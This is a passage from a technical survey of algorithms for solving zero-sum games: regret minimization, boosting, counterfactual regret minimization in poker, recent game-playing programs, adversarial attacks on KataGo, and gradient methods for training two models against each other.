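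Reducing the gap to 0.001 takes 100 times as many rounds, almost 14 million. Adding moves has a much smaller effect, because the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 moves to a million doubles that number, although each round also takes longer unless there is a shortcut for finding a best response. For a small game that needs an exact answer, the linear program is clearly the better choice.

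### Boosting as a game

Sometimes such a shortcut exists, and one side of the game can then be very large. *Boosting* is an example. It combines many weak classifiers, each only slightly better than guessing, into a strong one. Freund and Schapire treat it as a zero-sum game in which one player picks a classifier and the other picks a training example. The first player gets 1 if the classifier labels the example correctly and 0 if not. A mixed strategy for the first player is a weighted vote among the classifiers, and a mixed strategy for the second is a weighting of the examples.

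Suppose that for every weighting of the examples, some classifier gets at least 1/2 + γ of the weight right, where γ is its edge over chance. Then the min-max of the game, in which the second player chooses the weighting first, is at least 1/2 + γ. By the minimax theorem, the max-min is at least 1/2 + γ too. So there is a single weighted vote in which, on every training example, classifiers holding at least 1/2 + γ of the vote are right. Since this is more than half, the majority vote classifies every training example correctly.

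For instance, three classifiers might each misclassify a different one of three examples. Whatever the weighting, the lightest example has at most 1/3 of the weight, so the classifier that gets it wrong is right on at least 2/3, and the edge is 1/6. If the three classifiers vote equally, each example gets two correct votes, so the majority is right on all three.

The assumption about *every* weighting is strong. Suppose the training data contain the same photograph twice, once labelled "cat" and once "dog". If a weighting puts half the weight on each copy, every classifier has accuracy exactly 1/2, so none has an edge, and no vote among them can label both copies correctly.

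The vote can be found by using multiplicative weights to choose the weighting in each round and an ordinary learning algorithm to return a classifier with edge γ on it. Examples that the last classifier got wrong gain weight relative to the rest. The average accuracy over the rounds is at least 1/2 + γ. With N examples and T rounds, the regret bound implies that the share of classifiers that are correct on any single example is at most √(2 ln N / T) below this average. Once this quantity is below γ, a simple majority of the classifiers is correct on every example. With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.1, this takes 1,382 rounds.

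AdaBoost, the version that Freund and Schapire published in 1997, needs a quarter as many rounds and doesn't require knowing γ beforehand. In each round it computes the new classifier's weighted error e and multiplies the weight of each correctly labelled example by β = e/(1 − e). With an error of 0.4, β is 2/3. The total weight of the correctly labelled examples falls from 0.6 to 0.4, which equals the weight of the mislabelled ones, so the classifier would do no better than chance on the new weighting. In the final vote, the classifier has weight ln(1/β), which is 0.41 for an error of 0.4 and 2.20 for an error of 0.1, so more accurate classifiers count for more.

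The guarantee follows from keeping track of the total weight, which starts at 1. In each round, the wrong examples keep their share e and the correct ones shrink from 1 − e to e, so the total is multiplied by 2e. If the final vote is wrong on an example, the classifiers that labelled it correctly held at most half of the voting weight. That example's weight has therefore shrunk by no more than the product of √β over all rounds. Dividing one product by the other shows that the fraction of examples the vote gets wrong is at most the product, over all rounds, of

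2e/√β = 2√(e(1 − e)) = √(1 − 4γ²)

where γ is now the edge of that round's classifier. If every edge is at least 0.1, the fraction after T rounds is at most e^(−0.02T), with e here the base of natural logarithms. At 346 rounds this is 0.00099. A single mistake among 1,000 examples would already be a fraction of 0.001, so there can be none.

The results so far apply only to the training examples. For new data, Freund and Schapire bound the VC dimension of the final vote. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Even if the weak classifiers have a VC dimension of only 2, the bound for 346 rounds is above 20,000, which is far too large to give any guarantee with 1,000 examples. Freund and Schapire also expect the edge to shrink in practice, as the weighting moves toward the hardest examples.

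### Blackwell's theorem and regret matching

David Blackwell had found another route to low regret in 1956, by studying games whose payoffs are lists of numbers. A candidate might, for example, keep separate counts of young and old voters. A set of lists is *approachable* if the player can make the average payoff converge to the set whatever the opponent does. *Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) states Blackwell's theorem that a closed, convex set is approachable if and only if every half-space containing it is approachable. A half-space is the region where one linear inequality holds, so testing whether it is approachable is an ordinary zero-sum game with a single number as its payoff.

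The proof gives the player a strategy. When the average payoff is outside the set, the player finds the nearest point of the set and takes the half-space whose boundary passes through that point, at right angles to the line from the average. The player then chooses a mixture that keeps the next expected payoff inside this half-space. After T rounds, the distance from the average payoff to the set shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, according to *Solving optimization problems with Blackwell approachability* (2022).

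To apply this framework to regret, let the payoff list have one entry for each move, equal to what the move would have earned in that round minus what the player expected to earn. The player has no regret if every entry of the average list is zero or negative, so the set to approach consists of all lists with no positive entries. The point in this set nearest to the average is the average with its positive entries replaced by zero. Let R be the list of positive average regrets, with zeros elsewhere. The player needs a mixture for which R₁ × (entry for move 1) + R₂ × (entry for move 2) + … is never positive, where the entries are those of the next round. *Regret matching* plays each move with probability proportional to its entry in R, which makes this sum exactly zero whatever the opponent does.

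In the four rounds described earlier, he built up regrets of 3 for the economy and 4 for society, so in round 5 he chooses the economy with probability 3/7, which happens to be his equilibrium probability. If she then talks about morality, his regrets become 41/7 and 13/7, and he chooses the economy in round 6 with probability 41/54, or about 0.76.

Because the sum above is zero, the squared length of R increases each round by at most the squared length of the new payoff list, which is at most n when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The regret after T rounds is therefore at most √(nT). For large n, this bound is much worse than √(2T ln n). With 1,000 moves and a best-responding opponent, it guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after 10 million rounds. But regret matching has no step size to set, and it often does much better than its bound. Poker programs use it inside a method for games with many turns.

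Blackwell's theorem yields a low-regret rule, and Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan showed in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (2010) that a low-regret rule also yields Blackwell's theorem. In each round, the rule chooses a half-space to aim for, and the player keeps the expected payoff inside it. The distance from the average payoff to the set is the largest amount by which the average payoff violates any of the half-spaces. This amount is at most the rule's average regret, so the distance shrinks to zero.

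### The average and the last iterate

Everything so far concerns the average strategy. The last iterate, the strategy a player holds at the end, may be no better than the first. In the run above, his probability of choosing the economy moves between 0.383 and 0.524 forever. If both candidates use multiplicative weights, he raises this probability whenever she chooses morality with probability above 2/7, and she chooses morality less whenever his probability is above 3/7. Their strategies circle the equilibrium, and each step moves them slightly further from it because the steps have a finite size.

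The need to average strategies matters most when the strategy is a neural network. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that it is not clear how to average the strategies of neural networks, since averaging their weights does not average their behaviour. A player can save every past network and draw one at random before each game, but that takes a lot of storage. Averages also do not protect a player who has to use the current strategy while still learning.

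*Optimistic* updates help with both problems. An optimistic player counts the latest round's payoffs twice, as a forecast of the next round. This forecast is good if the opponent changes slowly, as both players do when they take small steps. The gap of the averages then shrinks like 1/T instead of 1/√T. The last iterate also converges, and in the long run its distance from equilibrium falls by a fixed percentage each round, but that percentage depends on the game and can be tiny. Fiegel and colleagues cite a 2024 result that for some optimistic methods, no 1/T guarantee for the last iterate can hold across all games.

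Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, analyse a variant with two steps per round. Each player first takes a large trial step toward a best response, then a small real step based on the opponent's trial strategy. The duality gap also falls geometrically, at a rate that depends on the game, and in experiments the method matched or beat optimistic gradient descent-ascent. They also prove that the method is not a low-regret rule, so it can compute an equilibrium but gives no general protection against an opponent who plays by other rules.

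Regret matching has the same trouble with the last iterate, and a popular variant that resets negative regrets to zero fails to converge in a game with three moves per player. In *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, Li and Huang (2026) study a version that adds a look-ahead step and scales its updates by the length of the regret vector. They prove that its last iterate converges to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game, even when the game has several. They also derive a formula for the speed of convergence near a unique equilibrium. In the 184 of 216 random games where they could measure the limit precisely, the median ratio of predicted to actual speed was 1.000.

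If each player sees the payoffs of all moves, a general method can also turn averages into last iterates. Each player runs a low-regret rule privately and, in each round, plays the average of the strategies the rule has produced so far. The rule needs only the payoffs against the opponent's newest private strategy. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, the player can calculate these in round t by multiplying that round's payoffs by t and subtracting t − 1 times the previous round's payoffs. The last iterate is itself an average of the private strategies, so the average's guarantee applies to it.

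### Using fewer looks at the table

Algorithms can also be compared by how often they use the payoff table. One *matrix-vector product* per player gives the expected payoffs of all that player's moves against the opponent's current mixture. Ignoring logarithmic factors, plain multiplicative weights needs about ε⁻² of these products to reach a gap of ε, and optimistic methods need about ε⁻¹. The ε⁻¹ rate was the best known for two decades, until a 2025 result lowered it to ε^(−8/9).

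Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2026), in *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity*, reduced the number of matrix-vector products to about ε^(−2/3). For a gap of one millionth, that is 10,000 products instead of a million, again ignoring logarithms. The algorithm solves a series of easier games that penalize large departures from the current strategies, while building an approximation of the payoff table. Any product that brings it no closer to a solution must provide new information about the table, which can happen only a limited number of times. Low-regret rules alone could not achieve this, because they must work against any opponent and so cannot do better than ε⁻¹.

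The exponent cannot be improved. Kornowski and Shamir had proved this for deterministic algorithms, and *Randomized Matvec Lower Bounds for Simplex-Based Matrix Games* (Wu and Fang, 2026) proves it for randomized ones, with nearly all the research carried out by an AI system. Both results apply to games whose number of moves grows as ε shrinks. In a game with 1,000 moves a side, 1,000 products are enough to read off the entire table, so for very small ε it is better to read off the table and solve the linear program. Karmarkar and colleagues caution that fewer products do not necessarily mean a shorter running time, since the algorithm does more work between them.

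### Seeing only one's own payoff

In many real games, a player learns only what the chosen move earned, not what the others would have earned. This is called *bandit feedback*, after slot machines. The player usually compensates by dividing the observed payoff by the probability of the chosen move and recording 0 for the others. For example, a player who chooses the economy with probability 0.4 and loses 1 records −2.5 for the economy and 0 for society. Over many rounds, the records average out to the true payoffs, but they are noisy when probabilities are small. The average strategies still converge at the rate 1/√T, with a factor of about √n instead of √(ln n).

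The last iterate does worse, and Fiegel and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable if players cannot see each other's moves. Their example is equivalent to this game, where he wins 1 with the probability shown and otherwise gets 0:

| | Her first move | Her second move |
|---|---|---|
| His first move | 1/3 + ε | 2/3 − ε |
| His second move | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Her equilibrium strategy is to toss a fair coin, whatever ε is. His depends on ε: he should choose the first move with probability 0.59 if ε is 0.05, and 0.43 if it is −0.05. But when she tosses a fair coin, both his moves win half the time for every ε, so he can learn about ε only while she deviates from equilibrium. If her probabilities are off by d, his chance of winning changes with ε by an amount proportional to dε, and detecting this takes on the order of 1/(dε)² rounds. If d could stay large throughout, he would need about 1/ε²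 rounds, which gives the usual 1/√T rate. But if her strategy also has to be within about ε of equilibrium, d is at most about ε and he needs about 1/ε⁴ rounds, so the gap shrinks only like T^(−1/4).

The limit improves slightly to T^(−1/3) if only the expected gap has to be small, because both players can then explore aggressively in a few rounds. Fiegel and colleagues give algorithms that achieve these rates up to logarithmic factors.

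If he can see which move she made, he can estimate each cell of the first row separately, so the coin no longer hides ε by averaging the two. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...* that the last iterate can then converge at the rate 1/√T with high probability. Their algorithm repeatedly estimates the payoff table, solves a modified game that keeps every move's probability above zero, and holds the solution fixed for twice as many rounds as the time before. They mention pricing, where companies see their competitors' prices, and learning from human preferences, where the algorithm chooses both of the answers that a person compares.

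Leaving out constants and logarithms, the rates for the duality gap compare as follows:

| What each player sees | Average strategies | Last iterate |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs of all moves, plain updates | 1/√T | May not converge |
| Payoffs of all moves, optimistic updates | 1/T | Geometric, at a speed that depends on the game |
| Own payoff only | 1/√T | T^(−1/3) in expectation, T^(−1/4) with high probability |
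| Own payoff and opponent's move | 1/√T | 1/√T |

If the guarantee has to hold with high probability, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 10,000 rounds in one of the last two rows and 100 million in the other.

These rates leave out the number of moves per side, n, which matters a great deal. Hait and colleagues prove a bound proportional to n²/√T after T rounds. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, reduced it to √(n/T), which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. With 100 moves a side, this cuts the number of rounds needed for the same bound by a factor of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The constants are still very large. Each phase of Zhang's algorithm halves the guaranteed gap. With ten moves a side, payoffs between −1 and 1, and 95% confidence, the published settings make the first phase last at least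 48 million rounds, and that phase lowers the guaranteed gap only from 2 to 1.

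## Solving games too large to write down

Multiplicative weights does not need the full payoff table, but it keeps a weight for every pure strategy. In a game with several turns, each extra choice between two moves doubles the number of pure strategies. The methods that solve large games avoid this growth by working on one situation at a time, or on a small part of the game.

### Information sets

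Kuhn poker, a textbook game that Harold Kuhn published in 1950, has two players and three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and takes a card. The first player can check or bet one more chip. If the first player bets, the second can fold or call by matching the bet. If the first player checks, the second can also check, or can bet, and then the first must fold or call. A player who folds loses one chip. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins one chip if there was no bet and two if there was.

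Neither player can see the other's card. An *information set* is a group of positions that the player whose turn it is cannot tell apart, so the player has to use the same strategy in all of them. If he holds the queen, checks, and sees her bet, she could have the jack or the king, so his information set contains two positions. Each player has six information sets with two moves in each, and therefore 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies.

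The value of a chess position depends only on what can happen from there on, but when cards are hidden, it also depends on what the players would have done in other positions. Suppose that after he checks, she always bets the king and bets the jack with probability b. If he calls with the queen, he wins 2 from the jack and loses 2 to the king, for an average of 2(b − 1)/(b + 1). Folding loses him 1, so he should call if b is above 1/3. His best move therefore depends on how she would have played a jack, even when she holds the king.

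Her own decisions depend on each other in the same way. If she never bet the jack, he would fold every queen, and her bets with the king would earn less.

In equilibrium, b is exactly 1/3. One equilibrium strategy for him is to check every time, then call a bet always with the king, one time in three with the queen, and never with the jack. She checks the queen. His average result for each deal is then:

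| His card | Her card | Play after he checks | His average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | She checks | −1 |
| Jack | King | She bets, he folds | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | She bets 1/3 of the time, he calls 1/3 of her bets | 2/3 |
| Queen | King | She bets, he calls 1/3 of the time | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | She bets 1/3 of the time, he calls | 4/3 |
| King | Queen | She checks | 1 |

The six deals are equally likely and the gains add up to −1/3, so the game is worth −1/18 to him.

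### Counterfactual regret minimization

*Counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, runs a separate copy of regret matching at each information set. To judge a single move while the rest of the game is also changing, it uses the move's counterfactual value. This is the sum of the expected payoffs after the move from each position in the information set, each weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent's moves lead to that position, assuming the player does everything to reach it. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) divides this sum by the total weight to get an average. CFR keeps the weights when adding up regrets, so situations that rarely arise count for less.

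Each round has three steps:

1. At every information set, calculate the counterfactual value of each move and of the current mixture.
2. Add the difference between the two to the move's running regret.
3. In the next round, play each move with probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero.

Suppose both players start by tossing a fair coin at every decision, and consider his first move with the jack. If he bets, she folds half the time, so he averages (1 − 2)/2 = −1/2. If he checks, he loses 1 when she checks and an average of 1.5 when she bets, because he then folds or calls with equal probability. That averages −5/4. He holds the jack in two of the six possible deals, so the counterfactual values are −1/2 × 2/6 = −4/24 for betting and −5/4 × 2/6 = −10/24 for checking. His current mixture of the two averages −7/24. Subtracting this average from each value gives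 a regret of 3/24 for betting and −3/24 for checking, so in round 2 he bets every jack.

By the same calculation at the other information sets, in round 2 she calls every bet with the queen or king and bets after every check, and he folds the jack if she bets. Betting the jack now loses 2 each time, while checking and folding loses 1. The values of betting and checking are −16/24 and −8/24, so the regret for betting stays the same and the regret for checking rises by 8/24. The total regrets are now 3/24 for betting and 5/24 for checking, so in round 3 he bets the jack with probability 3/8.

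As with the earlier methods, the guarantee is for the average strategy. The average at an information set weights each round's strategy by the probability that the player's own earlier moves would have led there. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. Each of those regrets grows no faster than √T, so the duality gap of the average strategies shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. A player who chooses between two moves at each of 40 information sets needs to store 40 pairs of regrets instead of about a trillion weights.

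In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues used a variant of CFR to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The exploitability of their strategy was so low that a person could not reliably distinguish it from a perfect one in a lifetime of play. No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount and is far too large for CFR to traverse in full. In 2017, Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four top professionals at it over 120,000 hands. Libratus combined CFR with abstraction and subgame solving, two ways of making the game smaller.

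### Solving a smaller game

*Abstraction* means merging similar situations and solving the simplified game. Sometimes this loses no accuracy. A player in Texas hold'em can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards, but the suits are interchangeable before any shared cards appear, so there are only 169 kinds of hand at that stage.

Merging hands of different strength can weaken a player's strategy. If the first player in Kuhn poker had to play the queen and the king identically, the most he could guarantee would be −1/9, twice his loss in the full game. He would do this by always checking, folding the jack to a bet, and calling with the queen or king two times in three. Abstraction works well when the merged situations call for similar play. Kevin Waugh and colleagues showed in 2009 that a finer abstraction can also produce a more exploitable strategy than a coarser one.

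*Subgame solving* starts from a rough strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint, and recalculates the strategy for the part the players have reached. This helps when there is time to compute during play. In chess, a program can analyse the current position without considering how it arose. Doing the same in a game with hidden information can go badly wrong, as Kubicek and colleagues show with a small game. One player secretly picks heads or tails, and the other guesses. The guesser wins 1 for matching heads, 2 for matching tails, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability 2/3, and the guesser wins 2/3 on average.

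If he recalculates his guess assuming that she has played her equilibrium strategy, guessing heads would earn him 2/3 on average and guessing tails 2 × 1/3 = 2/3. Every strategy therefore looks optimal, including always guessing tails. But if he always guessed tails, she could switch to heads and he would win nothing.

The safe method gives her a hypothetical choice at the start of the subgame between entering it and stopping with what she would have got against the blueprint. If his blueprint is a fair coin, he gets 1/2 when she stops after choosing heads and 1 when she stops after choosing tails. She would do better to enter with heads if he guessed heads less than half the time, and with tails if he guessed heads more than half the time. So the safe solution here is the fair coin again, which still guarantees him 1/6 less than the value of the game. The method guarantees only that the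 new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. In practice it often improves on the blueprint in larger subgames, where there are later mistakes to correct.

### Growing a game from a few strategies

*Double oracle*, a method from 2003, starts with a few pure strategies for each player and exactly solves the small game limited to those strategies. Each player then adds a best response to the opponent's strategy in that solution, and the process repeats until neither player's best response improves their payoff.

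In the earlier game, both players pick a number between 0 and 1 and she pays him the squared distance. If each starts with only 0, he adds 1 and then she adds 1 too. Both now mix 0 and 1 evenly, and her best response to his mix is 1/2. Once she adds it, the small game has two moves for him and three for her, and in its solution she plays 1/2 while he still mixes evenly. Neither player has a better reply among the infinitely many moves of the full game, so this solves the full game too.

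*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) extend this to games where nobody can calculate a best response exactly. Reinforcement learning trains an approximate one, and simulated matches fill in the table. This works well if a few strategies are enough for an equilibrium. But each new strategy requires another training run, and in some games the process stops only after adding nearly every strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the method starts with rock, it has to add both paper and scissors.

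### Regularized self-play

In plain self-play, a single network plays against itself and a *policy gradient* method makes the moves that did better than expected more likely. Researchers long considered this unsuitable for games with hidden information, because the strategies tend to circle as they did in the election. *Regularization* adds a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy, which Kubicek and colleagues call a magnet. At each information set, the player maximizes

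Σ π(a)q(a) − η·KL(π, magnet)

where π(a) is the probability of move a, q(a) is its counterfactual value, KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The solution plays each move with probability proportional to its magnet probability times e^(q(a)/η).

The penalty damps the circling but also moves the equilibrium. In the election, if both magnets are fair coins and η is 1, he chooses the economy with probability 0.54 instead of 3/7 (about 0.43). With η at 0.1, the probability is 0.44. To approach the true equilibrium, training has to reduce η gradually or let the magnet slowly follow the current strategy. The convergence proofs apply most directly to strategies for the whole game, but a network outputs a separate mixture for each situation. Kubicek and colleagues cite a recent extension to that case.

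Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, compared generic policy gradients with deep-learning methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR. They ran more than 7,000 training runs and wrote software to compute exact exploitability in five large games. The specialized methods did no better than the policy gradients. This is a good reason to try regularized self-play first when a network has to represent the strategy, but it isn't evidence against CFR in games small enough to store a regret for every move.

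Regularization also limits the damage from further training during a match. Kubicek and colleagues prove that if the players retrain on the whole game until they reach the regularized equilibrium, using a fixed magnet with exploitability ε, the new exploitability is at most ε + R√(4ε/η), where R is the largest absolute payoff. This bound is loose, since it equals 0.21 for ε = 0.01 and R = η = 1. In practice, a program that trained further during play won more than 80% of its Battleship games against one that didn't.

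### Three recent systems

| System | Game | Computing | Record against leading players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos | Stratego | 16 GPUs for a week, then 4 for four days | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws |
| Obscuro | Fog of War chess | Consumer hardware during play | 16 wins, 4 losses |
| Straka and colleagues' agent | Generals.io | 4 GPUs for a week | 189–67 and 32–18 |

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ ways. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) describe Ataraxos, a Stratego program that learned through regularized self-play. They began training with strong regularization and large updates, and later reduced both. When they reduced regularization too quickly, play improved fast at first, but then the strategy lost its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit.

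A second network learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos sampled possible arrangements from this network, played candidate moves forward in 1,000 simulations, and made one more regularized update to its strategy for that decision. This took about 1.26 seconds. Training cost a few thousand dollars, and the main run used roughly 1/500 as much computation as an earlier Stratego project that did not reach the top human level.

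The opponent in the 20-game series was Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. He had three weeks, knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and earned extra money for each win or draw. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship. These results are strong evidence of playing strength, and the series is better evidence than a short match would be because Niemeijer had a chance to look for weaknesses.

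Fog of War chess shows each player only the squares their own pieces can move to. The subgame methods from poker are hard to apply here because they start from every position consistent with the players' common knowledge. Two-player hold'em has at most about 1.6 million such positions, but Fog of War chess can have 10¹⁸, according to Zhang and Sandholm's *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2026). Their program, Obscuro, keeps a list of positions consistent with its own observations, usually no more than a million, and samples a few hundred of them for each move. It leaves out a position from its earlier calculations if it knows the opponent knows that it has ruled that position out. It then solves the resulting game with a version of CFR, extends the promising lines and repeats. The chess engine Stockfish evaluates the positions where the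 search stops.

This shortcut gives up the safety guarantee, because the omitted positions may matter. Obscuro still beat the world's top-ranked player 16–4 and scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program. It also randomizes among at most three moves, and it scored 70.2% against a version without this limit. An equilibrium may require randomizing among more moves, so a change that wins more matches could make a program more exploitable.

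Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players expand across a partly hidden map to capture the opponent's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) trained an agent by plain self-play, with a bonus for randomness and a reward based only on winning or losing. Training began with the bases close together, so that wins were frequent enough to learn from, and moved them apart in stages. During a two-month run on the public ladder, the agent came first in all ten weekly rankings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games.

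Straka and colleagues used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last 1,000 training iterations for play. The theory of average strategies does not cover averaged weights, but from iteration 4,000 on, the averaged network was stronger than the latest one at every checkpoint, by an average of 65 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 59% of games.

### Why winning matches is not enough

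A strategy's exploitability depends on the worst opponent it could face, so a match record against other opponents doesn't measure it. In small games, a program can measure exploitability directly by calculating the best response. *Student of Games* (2021) did this for a single algorithm that plays both chess-like and poker-like games, and found that exploitability in Leduc poker fell with more training and search. It also notes that standard self-play reinforcement learning does not guarantee this improvement in games of this kind.

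For larger games, the practical way to test a program is to freeze it and train an attacker against it. The attacker's results give a lower bound on the program's exploitability. A failed attack proves little, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) applied this test to KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network to predict replies, but had no access to its weights. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, well above what it needs for superhuman play. The attack could still succeed when KataGo examined ten million. In most of the successful attacks, KataGo is led to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group and evaluates the ring as safe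 until it is too late to save it.

Go is a zero-sum game with no hidden information, so a perfect player who alternates colours wins at least half the games against anyone, if there are no draws. KataGo won only 2.7% of its games against the attacker, so its exploitability was at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50, even though it could beat any human in normal play. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs easily beat the attacker. A human expert also learned the attack and, without computer help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

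### Attempts to repair the Go programs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs by training new attackers against each repaired program.

KataGo's developers had tried the first repair. From December 2022, they began a small share of the self-play games from positions typical of the attack. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker but not against new ones. One new attacker beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 positions per move, although *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that this fell to 27% at 65,536. Another attacker, trained with 6% as much computing power as KataGo, found an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 positions per move. The developers added examples of both attacks to the training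 data, but a further attacker then beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 positions per move.

The second repair alternated between training the attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. With a modest amount of search, the final defender usually beat every attacker it had trained against. A newly trained attacker, using less than 5% of the defender's compute, then won 81% of games against it when the defender searched 512 positions per move. The defenders had learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general rule, and most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. A human would find them about as easy to stop as the earlier ones.

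For the third repair, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network used in most Go programs with a transformer. A convolutional network builds up a view of the board from small neighbourhoods, while a transformer can relate distant points directly. The new program still lost to ring attacks, which led them to suspect that the weakness came from self-play, because a program that only plays itself may rarely see such positions. *ResTNet* (2024) reported better results from combining both types of network, with the attack's success rate falling from 70.44% to 23.91%. But that figure was measured against an existing attacker, and the earlier repairs had also looked good until someone trained a new attacker.

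KataGo has changed since these tests. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training against blind spots continued through 2025, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that KataGo now also has transformer networks. The win rates against the 2023 and 2024 networks do not carry over to the newer ones. Testing how exploitable those are would require new attackers.

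Results in normal play cannot settle the question. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest professional, became the first player to beat KataGo in an official game. He received a two-stone handicap, while the 2022 attacker had beaten an earlier KataGo without one.

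## Training two models against each other with gradients

A neural network has too many possible weight settings to list in a payoff table, so training relies on the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises an objective fastest. The simplest way to train two networks against each other is *gradient descent-ascent*, in which one network steps down the gradient of a shared objective while the other steps up.

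Simultaneous gradient updates fail on a very simple game. One player picks any number x, the other picks any number y, and the first pays the second xy. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. The derivative of xy is y with respect to x and x with respect to y, so with step size η the first player moves to x − ηy and the second moves to y + ηx. This update multiplies the pair (x, y) by the matrix with rows (1, −η) and (η, 1).

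Any matrix with rows (a, −b) and (b, a) rotates the pair around the origin and multiplies its distance from the origin by √(a² + b²). Here the factor is √(1 + η²), which is greater than 1 for every step size. At η = 0.1, each step takes the players 0.5% further from equilibrium. After 1,000 steps, they have circled the equilibrium about 16 times and are 1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145 times as far from it as when they started.

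*Extragradient*, a method from 1976, adds a look-ahead. Both players take a trial step to x − ηy and y + ηx, compute the gradients there, and apply those gradients from their original positions. She moves to x − η(y + ηx) = (1 − η²)x − ηy, and he moves to (1 − η²)y + ηx. With a = 1 − η² and b = η, each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴. At η = 0.1 this factor is 0.9901, so 1,000 steps leave 0.9901⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7% of the original distance. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) derives both factors and extends them to games with many variables.

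### Other ways to change the update

With *alternating* updates, she moves first and he responds to her new number. The matrix then has rows (1, −η) and (η, 1 − η²), and its determinant is exactly 1. For any step size below 2, x² − ηxy + y² never changes, so the players stay on an ellipse. At η = 0.1, they stay within about 5% of their starting distance.

Averaging now brings the players close to equilibrium. Each of her moves is −η times his current number, so the sum of his numbers equals, in size, her total displacement divided by η. If they start at distance 1, that displacement is at most about 2, so after 1,000 steps with η = 0.1 the average is within about 2/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.02 of equilibrium. By the same calculation, simultaneous updates leave the average 1.45 from equilibrium and still moving away.

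*Optimistic* updates, also used in matrix games, follow twice the current gradient minus the previous one. They leave about 0.6% of the initial distance to equilibrium after 1,000 steps. They compute one gradient per player per step and extragradient computes two, so with 1,000 gradients per player, extragradient would take 500 steps and still have 8% of the distance left.

Regularization can have the same effect as extragradient. Adding (μ/2)x² − (μ/2)y² to the objective penalizes both players for choosing large numbers, and simultaneous updates then have a = 1 − ημ and b = η. If μ equals η, this is the extragradient matrix. If μ is below about 0.05 at η = 0.1, the players still diverge. The penalty can also move the equilibrium. On (x − 1)(y − 1) with μ = 0.1, the players settle near (1.09, 0.89), while extragradient without the penalty converges to the original equilibrium at (1, 1).

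Unequal learning rates do not help in this game. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018) shows that the behaviour depends only on the product of the two rates, so training with rates of 0.01 and 1 diverges as fast as with 0.1 and 0.1. It also shows that alternating updates converge if each player reverses a well-chosen part of its previous step.

| Method, with η = 0.1 | Distance left after 1,000 steps | Gradients per player per step |
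|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 14,500% | 1 |
| Alternating | 95–105% | 1 |
| Alternating, averaged | At most about 2% | 1 |
| Extragradient | 0.7% | 2 |
| Optimistic | 0.6% | 1 |
| Simultaneous, with penalty μ = 0.1 | 0.7% | 1 |

Extragradient can converge much faster with two different step sizes, a variant that *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (2019) analyses. With a trial step of 1 and a real step of 0.1, the squared distance to the equilibrium falls by 18% per step, so 50 steps make about as much progress as 1,000 steps with both sizes set to 0.1.

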